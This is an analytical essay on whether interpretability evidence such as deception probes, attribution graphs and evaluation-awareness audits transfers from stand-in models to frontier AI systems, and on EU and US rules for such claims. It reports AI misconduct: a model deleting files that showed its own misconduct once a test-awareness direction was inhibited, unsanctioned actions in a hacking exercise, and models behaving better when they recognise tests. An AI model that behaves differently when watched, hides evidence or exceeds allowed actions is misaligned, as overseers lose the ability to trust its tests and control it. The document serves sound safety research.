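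The most encouraging evidence comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. Their most elaborate probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on a hidden-goal problem, in which two models deny having a certain goal and only one is telling the truth. The UK institute's probes had failed on the same kind of problem. With the written reasoning removed, nobody could tell the transcripts apart by reading them, but the probe reached an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94 per cent of the lies with a false positive rate of 3 per cent.

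The two results are compatible because Hollinsworth and colleagues used a different method. Together they suggest that trained lies leave traces that a good enough probe can detect, and that the simple 2025 method often misses them. A developer who cites the new result has to use the new method. It would also need to explain why the result should hold for its own system, since researchers had planted the hidden goals in the models they tested.

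Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models. Cooney and colleagues mention one earlier test on a closed commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which probes of the original type performed poorly. A result from one model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the trend with model size as settled.

### Moving a trained probe

A probe is a list of numbers specific to one model's coordinates, and the same positions in another model's activations may represent something quite different. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and dimensions. Probes copied directly from one model to the other did no better than chance.

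They got round this by describing every text through its relation to a few hundred reference texts, called anchors. Both models read the anchors. For each new text, they calculated the angle between its activations, u, and those of each anchor, a:

angle = arccos(u · a / (|u| |a|))

With 300 anchors, any model's representation of a text can be written as a list of 300 angles, one for each anchor. If a text about pastry is close to an anchor about bread and far from one about tax law in Llama, the same is probably true in Mistral, even though the two models' coordinates differ. A probe that takes these angles as input can therefore work on both models.

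Transferring a probe from one model to another often works. A probe that predicts the right answer to multiple-choice questions scored 0.948 when moved from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion, against 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. But a transferred probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem scored only 0.524 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785. The information was therefore present in GPT-OSS-20B, but the transferred probe did not detect it. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports a milder failure in two tiny Pythia models. Most transferred probes worked reasonably well, but those for code and for language did not until they were retrained on the new model.

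None of these probes was built to detect deception. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) did use anchors to move a deception probe between model families, with an average score of 0.933, or 0.821 when the style of lie also changed. This is the most direct evidence for the claim, but it is weak because the models were small and there were few facts to lie about. In the basic tests, the lies also came from a role-play prompt that looked nothing like the short, direct questions in the honest cases, so a probe could score well by recognising role-play.

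In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) found a more basic difficulty when they moved probes among six models by rotating one model's coordinates to line up with another's. Probes for properties of the input, such as whether a request is dangerous, kept at least 94 per cent of their advantage over chance. Probes for sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, did worse, and the standard type fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

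Part of the reason is that a dangerous request is dangerous whichever model receives it, whereas one model may give in to a user who pushes back when another does not. On the prompts where Alpman and Altun could compare the models, their agreement about when to give in was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that had learned exactly when Llama gives in would therefore make mistakes about Gemma even if the rotation were flawless. Deception is also something a model does, so it is probably more like sycophancy than like a dangerous request.

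A developer rarely needs this claim, because both methods require the target model's activations, and anyone who has those can usually train a new probe. Alpman and Altun say that retraining is normally better when the original examples are available. An outsider might have more use for a probe trained on another model, but has no activations to apply it to.

### Moving the error rate

A technique's error rate is one of the factors a judge can consider under Daubert. For a probe, a figure such as 1 per cent depends on the threshold and the conversations it is tested on, as well as on the probe itself.

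Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the original figure of 96 per cent only by copying what looks like a mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. When they set the threshold correctly, to flag 1 per cent of harmless answers, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the lies. The earlier threshold must have flagged more than 1 per cent of harmless answers.

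A monitor's false-positive rate can also differ between two ordinary sets of chats. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives an example, though its monitors detect harmful requests rather than deception. Thresholds that flag 1 per cent of harmless messages in one public collection of chats flag 2.0 to 3.6 per cent in another.

Suppose a frontier system has a million conversations, of which 100 involve deception, and the probe catches 73 of those.

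| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 9,999 | 1 in 138 |
| 1.1% | 10,999 | 1 in 152 |
| 2.0% | 19,998 | 1 in 275 |
| 3.6% | 35,996 | 1 in 494 |

Each rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate adds 1,000 false alarms, ten times the number of deceptive conversations. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, review takes about 840 hours at a rate of 1 per cent and 3,000 hours at 3.6 per cent. If the rate were 3.6 per cent, a developer that had hired staff for 840 hours of review would have to raise the threshold, and would then catch fewer than 73 of the 100 deceptive conversations.

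Larger shifts are possible. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts in one dataset, then tried it on harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. A probe moved from another model flagged 31 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent for a probe trained on the target model itself, so most of the increase came from the change of prompts rather than the change of model.

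A developer can easily close this part of the gap without Llama's figure. It can run the probe on a sample of its own system's ordinary conversations, nearly all of which are presumably honest, and set the threshold so that the probe flags conversations at a rate its reviewers can handle.

The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires known lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that there are no real examples of the case that worries people most, a highly capable system lying strategically about its own goals. Developers therefore have to use lies that they instructed or trained a model to tell. Even a developer that builds and tests the probe on the frontier system still has to justify applying results from those lies to lies the system might tell without such instruction or training.

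## Frontier models studied directly and through stand-ins

A developer can study its own large model directly because it has the weights and activations, so it doesn't have to argue from GPT-2 small or Llama. But large models are hard to interpret, so researchers sometimes build a simpler network and study that instead. When they do study the model itself, they often use an unfinished version and artificial tests.

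### A stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how Anthropic built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. The researchers kept the model's attention layers and replaced its neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to do a layer's work. It takes what goes into the neurons and predicts what comes out, using only a few features at a time:

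a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(m) = D(1, m) a(1) + D(2, m) a(2) + … + D(m, m) a(m)

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, and the matrix E(k) turns it into feature activations, a(k). JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The matrix D(k, m) gives what features at layer k contribute to the output of the neurons at layer m, so a feature can affect its own layer and every later one. The sum of these contributions, ŷ(m), is the transcoder's estimate of that output. Training makes the estimates more accurate and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once.

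The result is called a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues also built one for a small research model with 18 layers, and it chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. The 50 per cent figure does not apply to Haiku. Haiku's match might be lower, because they report a normalised error of 21.7 per cent for its transcoder's estimates, compared with 11.5 per cent for the small model.

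To study one prompt, the researchers correct the mismatch between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's estimate by adding the difference as an error term at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Haiku. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because a transcoder that had learned nothing would also match after the same correction, only with larger error terms.

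An attribution graph maps the corrected version's computation on that prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects them. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their influence on the output indicates how much of the computation the graph leaves unexplained.

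In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one.

### Checking the graph against the original

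The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should not have had that effect.

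Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

Even experiments on the model itself can have puzzling results. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, and Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then produce 92, from adding 6 to 6, but Haiku answered 91.

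In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The replacement model and the original also responded similarly one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew over further layers, so a single arrow in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of them.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. They call the examples "existence proofs" and suspect, but cannot guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. They found features for a rhyming word Haiku had yet to write in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

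The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why information moved from one token to another. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how Haiku identified that option as correct. For the same reason, a graph of the indirect-object task would leave out much of what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

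So a developer can use an attribution graph, together with interventions on the original model, to show that Haiku took a certain step on a certain prompt. Showing that Haiku took no deceptive step would be much harder, because such a step could be hidden in an error term or an attention pattern, or the transcoder might have no feature for it.

Other research supports the Dallas result. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found very similar two-step circuits in two closed models, including Haiku, and in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama study analyzed the model's own neurons, so the transcoder probably did not create the two steps.

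### OpenAI's sparse models and their bridges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make models readable from the start by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well.

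One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

In another task, the sparse model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which it does by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to choose the wrong ending, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is useful bridging evidence because the researchers derived the weakness from the sparse circuit before they found it in the dense models.

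The researchers also tried to connect the dense and sparse models with bridges. A bridge is a pair of maps, one that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that translates them back. They placed bridges throughout both networks and trained the sparse model so that a computation could switch networks at a bridge and still produce nearly the dense model's output.

They then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of mark to "single" and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model.

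A transcoder imitates the model in question but may reach its output by other steps. A sparse model does use the circuits found in it, but it is a different model, and that can matter a great deal. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated method could explain up to 20 to 30 per cent of the non-zero weights with a large effect on predictions in sparse models, but only 0 to 3 per cent of such weights in dense ones.

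Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a frontier model fully this way. They suggest building a bridged sparse model for one important subject, such as deception or refusal. This would give the developer in the invented safety report some of the missing evidence, if changes to the sparse model's refusal circuit had the predicted effects in the frontier system.

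### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers also study their large models directly. OpenAI did the earlier work on persona features in GPT-4o, and Google DeepMind did the work on multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla. Both works were research papers about particular mechanisms, not pre-release assessments of a model. Anthropic has included interpretability evidence in several of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

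In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, the company describes what it believed to be the first pre-release audit of a frontier language model's internals. The audit concentrated on evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to recognise that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it did so. If it behaved well because it had recognised the test, it might behave worse in use. Anthropic investigated as follows:

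1. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot, a saved copy of the model from partway through post-training, which is the training that follows the initial training on text.
2. It compared the features of an early snapshot with those of the final model on scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct. Several features related to fake or fictional content were among those that had strengthened most.
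3. It chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten came from the autoencoder and four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
4. It inhibited these directions by pushing the activations the opposite way, and recorded how the model behaved.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misconduct normally | Misconduct with a direction inhibited |
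|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could delete files that showed its own misconduct. It normally refused without mentioning a test, but when Anthropic inhibited one of the directions, it deleted the files without comment. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's behaviour even when it does not appear in the text. Inhibiting ten random features caused no misconduct on the invented temptations, so the result was not simply due to the size of the intervention.

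Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. It searched the features that had changed during training and found none for deception or secrecy, though it called these experiments "far from airtight". It also acknowledged that it had set the strength of the push by trial and error, and that the push might have slightly impaired the model's reasoning.

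### From a snapshot to the released model

Anthropic checked that the autoencoder worked about as well on other snapshots as on the one it had learned from. That is good evidence that the autoencoder can be used on other snapshots, but a finding made with it on one snapshot might not hold for another. When Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiment on an earlier snapshot, misconduct increased much more than in the final model, even though the tests and directions were the same and both snapshots came from the same training run.

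In another part of the audit, Anthropic wanted to know whether the features predicted misconduct when nobody interfered with them. It used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned the test so often that too few other responses remained to analyse. In 1,000 of the snapshot's responses, the features predicted misconduct weakly, though better than chance. The link may be stronger or weaker in the final model, and the experiment cannot show which. As with aflatoxin, the researchers used a substitute because they could not get the data they needed from the target.

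Another method in the card compares versions by exaggerating the difference between them. For each possible next token, Anthropic calculated:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the new model gives a token a score of 2 and the old one gives it 1, an α of 1 raises the score to 3. With Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made Sonnet 4.5 say more often, and sooner, that a scenario was a test. Amplification can help a developer notice rare behaviour, but the amplified model is another stand-in, so the developer still has to find out how often the released model behaves that way.

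According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the company again trained its autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training.

The same gap affects tests of what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 when Anthropic released the model on 9 November. The findings date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR concluded that the model was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, and that it probably could not fully automate AI research. Later training usually makes a model more capable, so the first conclusion likely holds for the released version, but the second is less secure.

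### From tests to use

Anthropic has continued to look for evaluation awareness in newer models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output.

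A description must carry information about the activation to allow an accurate reconstruction, but it need not be true when read as ordinary English. The researchers acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their findings with other methods.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that it had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. The size of those effects matters because a model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each.

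The card for Mythos 5.2 gives a figure for how often this might happen in tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator examines each test transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models.

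We can't tell from these percentages whether the choices would have been worse without the awareness. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or sign. The criticism seems fair, because the Sonnet 4.5 audit had tried to measure the effect by inhibiting the relevant directions. A correlation in the readings is also weaker evidence of a cause than an intervention would be.

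Tests may also be a poor guide for reasons other than awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. In August, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a hacking exercise in which it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

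The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off, so the rate of 9 in 43 is weak evidence about everyday use. It does show that a low rate of misbehaviour in one set of tests may not hold in another.

### From one release to the next

Claude Fable 5 was the general-release version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic inferred from the Mythos 5 tests that Fable 5 would be similarly aligned. This inference is a short step because the two differed mainly in their safeguards. It also applies to bad results, so the hacking exercise is evidence about the model inside Fable 5, although the safeguards might have prevented the same actions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the latest pair.

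Extending conclusions to a new model requires a larger inference. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic argued partly by comparison with Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It said Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties. The argument is sensible, but it depends on Fable 5's rating. The UK institute's report on Mythos 5, published eleven days later, also bears on Fable 5, so anyone who relies on the comparison has to consider whether the rating still holds.

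Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly makes this kind of inference when it cites the company's experience with earlier models as one argument against severe, widespread and undetected misalignment in current ones. It also argues from the current models' own training and test results. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Capabilities, at least, can change that way, as Chinchilla's did on multiple-choice questions.

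Comparing each model with the last can also hide a gradual rise in risk, because each comparison may look reassuring even if every release is slightly riskier than the one before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests for biological threats, and doubts that they would give advance warning of a dangerous model. He tentatively accepts the company's view that the risk of misalignment remains low for Mythos 5.2.

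### Four questions about one conclusion

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic calls its results "positive signs" that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned" and that awareness of tests does not fully explain its good behaviour. The experiments were the tests in the table and a set of 50 longer simulated conversations. The evidence came mostly from the final model, so in the experiments themselves the model studied differed little from the target system.

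Anthropic claims that Sonnet 4.5 would still do fairly well on the tests if it did not recognise them. It also makes a claim about the model in general, including how it behaves in use.

Inhibiting one direction does not necessarily make a model unaware that it is being tested, which matters for the claim about tests. Inhibition reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test, but some awareness may have remained in other directions, since Anthropic suspects that awareness has a complex representation. Even the worst result in its experiments may therefore understate how badly the model would behave if it took a scenario to be real.

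The evidence connecting the two is good for some tests. On financial crimes, the model seldom mentioned a test and never misbehaved, with or without inhibition. On research sabotage, it misbehaved in a few per cent of cases at most, compared with over 40 per cent for the unaltered Sonnet 4. The evidence from the invented temptations is less convincing. The model's highest rate of misbehaviour there was 8 to 9 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for Sonnet 4, and a difference of two or three prompts in 100 could easily be chance.

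The claim about the model in general has much less support. Anthropic writes in the same card that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough to give confidence about its behaviour in the real world. Anthropic could strengthen the evidence by measuring the features for fake and fictional content in a sample of real conversations, then designing tests in which those features are no more active than in the conversations. If Sonnet 4.5 also behaved well on those tests, it would be less likely that it did so because it recognised a test.

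## Safety decisions about AI: who carries the burden, and whether a court rule fits

When Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 posed little risk, it relied partly on its conclusions about Fable 5. The European Union has written rules for such arguments in the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on such models. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

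### The EU rule on similar models

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

The reference model has to qualify first:

- It was on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
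- The developer making the comparison knows enough about it. The code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs everything a full assessment would take, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer has looked for risks and does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
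- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the two, for example in architecture, capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. There are also no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

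The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. A web version, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, words the last two conditions differently. It requires benchmarks for both general and risk-specific capabilities, and it omits architecture from the list of differences. That omission could matter for a claim about a model's internals, though both versions keep the clause about other reasonable grounds.

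In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker imagines a developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that the large model is safe and gives the smaller two similar safeguards, it would have little extra work to do on them.

The code's benchmark condition lets a developer extend a conclusion only to a model that is about as capable as the reference model or less so. This rules out the step from a small open model to a frontier system in the invented safety report about refusals, because the frontier system would outscore the small model on almost any test. The condition makes sense for risks that depend on capability, because if Opus cannot help someone build a weapon, Haiku probably can't either. It makes less sense for misalignment, since a weaker model is not necessarily better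 behaved, as the comparison of Qwen with GPT-4o on the security-course code suggests.

The code requires less explanation than the Supreme Court did in Joiner. Joiner's experts had to show how and why the mouse results applied to him, whereas the developer needs only to know of no important difference between the models. A developer that has never examined how either model refuses requests will know of no difference in how they do it. This is close to the simple induction that Steel rejected. The safety margin is supposed to correct for ignorance, but the code does not specify its size, whereas regulators of food additives had a set factor of 100.

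The code sets a stricter requirement for the step from tests to real use. It requires evaluations to have "external validity", which a developer can show by documenting how test conditions differ from real ones. The code could have required similar documentation of how the new model differs from the reference model.

The missing explanation matters because the developer no longer has to have independent evaluators test the new model for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It still has to send the AI Office a report, but it need not publish even a summary for a similarly safe model. So the developer can skip the checks most likely to show that two models differ, based on its own judgement that they are alike. The AI Office could reduce this problem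 by choosing a few such models at random and asking for the full set of tests.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time in this field. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and released the model's successor in November. The developer may have to act sooner if a similar model is involved in a serious incident, which the code gives as an example of a reason to update a report.

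### The developer and the critic as proponents

Under the code, the developer is the proponent. Before releasing a model, it must give the AI Office a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power call this kind of structured argument a safety case. But the developer also decides whether its own argument succeeds, whereas in Joiner a judge ruled on the experts' testimony. The AI Office can question the developer's decision, but usually only after it has been made.

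A critic who warns of danger is also making a claim. Suppose an outside laboratory finds that an attacker can switch off the eight refusal components in the small open model, and announces that the frontier system has the same weakness. The developer's safety report and the laboratory's warning then rest on the same experiment, and neither includes evidence that results from the small model apply to the frontier system.

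The case for giving developers and critics the same burden of proof starts with the evidence, which is no stronger when the conclusion is alarming than when it is reassuring. Whoever makes a claim can also write down the reasons for it, while an opponent would have to guess them. If critics had no burden, developers would have to answer endless speculation, and it is much harder to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception than to explain why a particular finding should carry over from another model.

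But equal burdens don't guarantee an even-handed decision, because a default decides the outcome when neither side meets its burden. In Joiner, the default favoured the companies. If developers may release a model unless someone proves it dangerous, throwing out weak claims on both sides leads to release. Under the EU code it leads to the opposite result, because a signatory may proceed only after determining that the risks are acceptable. A proposal for a court-style test of AI claims therefore needs to specify the default.

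One reason to treat the two differently is that the developer has the weights, the training data and the staff to test its own claim. Another is that the developer collects the revenue, while other people may suffer much of the harm.

The code treats extrapolation differently depending on its purpose. Under one of its opening principles, a precautionary one, developers should extrapolate from trends in adoption and research to identify risks when the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. To find a risk acceptable, however, they need a justification and a safety margin. Listing a risk therefore takes less evidence than declaring it acceptable. The most important reason for such a difference is the consequences of each kind of mistake.

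### The cost of a wrong assurance and of a false alarm

Suppose the developer in the invented safety report must decide whether to release its frontier system with the refusal monitor. If it does and the monitor doesn't work, misuse will cost 100 million dollars. The developer could instead postpone the release and rebuild the monitor, which costs 5 million even if the monitor already worked. Or it could first switch off the corresponding components in the frontier system to see whether refusals stop. Suppose this test costs half a million and always reveals whether the monitor works, so the developer postpones only if it doesn't.

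If p is the probability that the monitor doesn't work, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 100p for releasing now, 5 for postponing and 0.5 + 5p for testing first.

| Chance that the monitor doesn't work | Release now | Postpone | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49 | 5 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the developer's assurance is more likely true than not, yet the expected loss from relying on it and releasing is almost ten times that from postponing. If those were the only two options, the developer should be more than 95 per cent sure before releasing. In the second row, a critic's warning that the monitor is broken is probably wrong, but postponing still has a lower expected loss than ignoring it. The "more likely than not" standard is therefore too lenient for the assurance and too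 strict for the warning.

Both results come from the same break-even point of 5 per cent, which is the loss from postponing divided by the loss from failure. This settles part of the dispute about burdens, because we can ask developers and critics for equally good explanations and still require much more certainty before relying on an assurance than before acting on a warning.

The difference depends on the stakes. If a failure cost only 10 million, the break-even point would be 50 per cent, matching the courtroom standard. At 8 million it would be 62.5 per cent, so even a warning that was probably correct might not justify postponing. A long delay in releasing a system that helps doctors diagnose patients could easily be the more expensive mistake.

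Testing first has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of failure is between about 0.5 and 90 per cent. A finding from an open model can therefore justify an experiment on the frontier system even when the chance of failure is far too low to justify holding the system back. Real tests are less reliable than the one assumed in the table, so the table overstates the value of testing.

A low threshold could also invite abuse. Almost anyone can claim a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and a thousand such warnings would cost 500 million dollars to test. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a frontier system, so we can judge whether 1 per cent is reasonable only by looking at the critic's reasons. At a minimum, the critic should explain why the finding might carry over and which experiment would settle whether it does.

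Rule 702's standard applies to the basis of an expert's opinion, not to the opinion itself, so none of this is a criticism of the rule. A judge could properly admit testimony from the developer's expert even if nobody should release the system based on that testimony alone.

### What outsiders can find out

Critics often argue from open models because they have nothing else to study. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe the same problem in lawsuits. A party challenging an AI system must show why it needs access before getting it, but often cannot do so without having seen the system. They call the result the "privatization of proof".

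Their clearest examples concern TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. In People v. Superior Court (Chubbs), a California appeals court refused in 2015 to let a defendant see the source code because it thought published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies gave him enough information. In State v. Pickett, a New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021.

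Pickett's side had pointed to FST, another DNA program based on the same method. People who examined FST's code had found that it left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA data, a choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned this from the description of the method, and the reviewers had seen the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

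This extrapolation from one system to another would have been weak proof that TrueAllele had the same fault, because two programs can share a method and differ in their code. But it was a good reason to examine TrueAllele, since the fault in the other program showed that software can have a serious fault that its published description doesn't reveal. Similarly, a weakness that a researcher finds in an open model may not prove anything about the frontier system, but it can support a request that the developer run a particular test.

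The Pickett court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies, and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. Similarly, most of what the public knows about the internals of frontier AI systems comes from the companies that built them. Most courts have nevertheless sided with TrueAllele's developer. Cen and colleagues found that judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which someone had sought the program's code.

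They propose that judges decide how much access to grant by testing its relevance, proportionality and necessity. The appropriate amount depends partly on the legal claim. Under this test, someone disputing a claim about refusals might get activations from a sample of refused requests but not the training data. They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A researcher who cannot see a model's internals might learn as much from enough queries, computing power and user logs.

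That may well work for a dispute about whether a system treats two groups differently, but it works less well for claims about mechanisms, as the Clock and Pizza networks show. An outsider who runs a million queries on the frontier system may still not know whether the system has the eight components.

Under the EU code, developers are to give evaluators adequate access for tests before release, including activations where appropriate and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The same terms apply to independent evaluators, but a developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified can go ahead without them if it allows for the added uncertainty.

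After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access, but this can be through an interface that shows only the model's outputs and any written reasoning. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

In the United States, outside auditors are due under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year.

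*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards, so the auditors could start work before there are any standards to check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. These are sensible questions, though Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from formal qualifications. By contrast, the EU code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free from its control.

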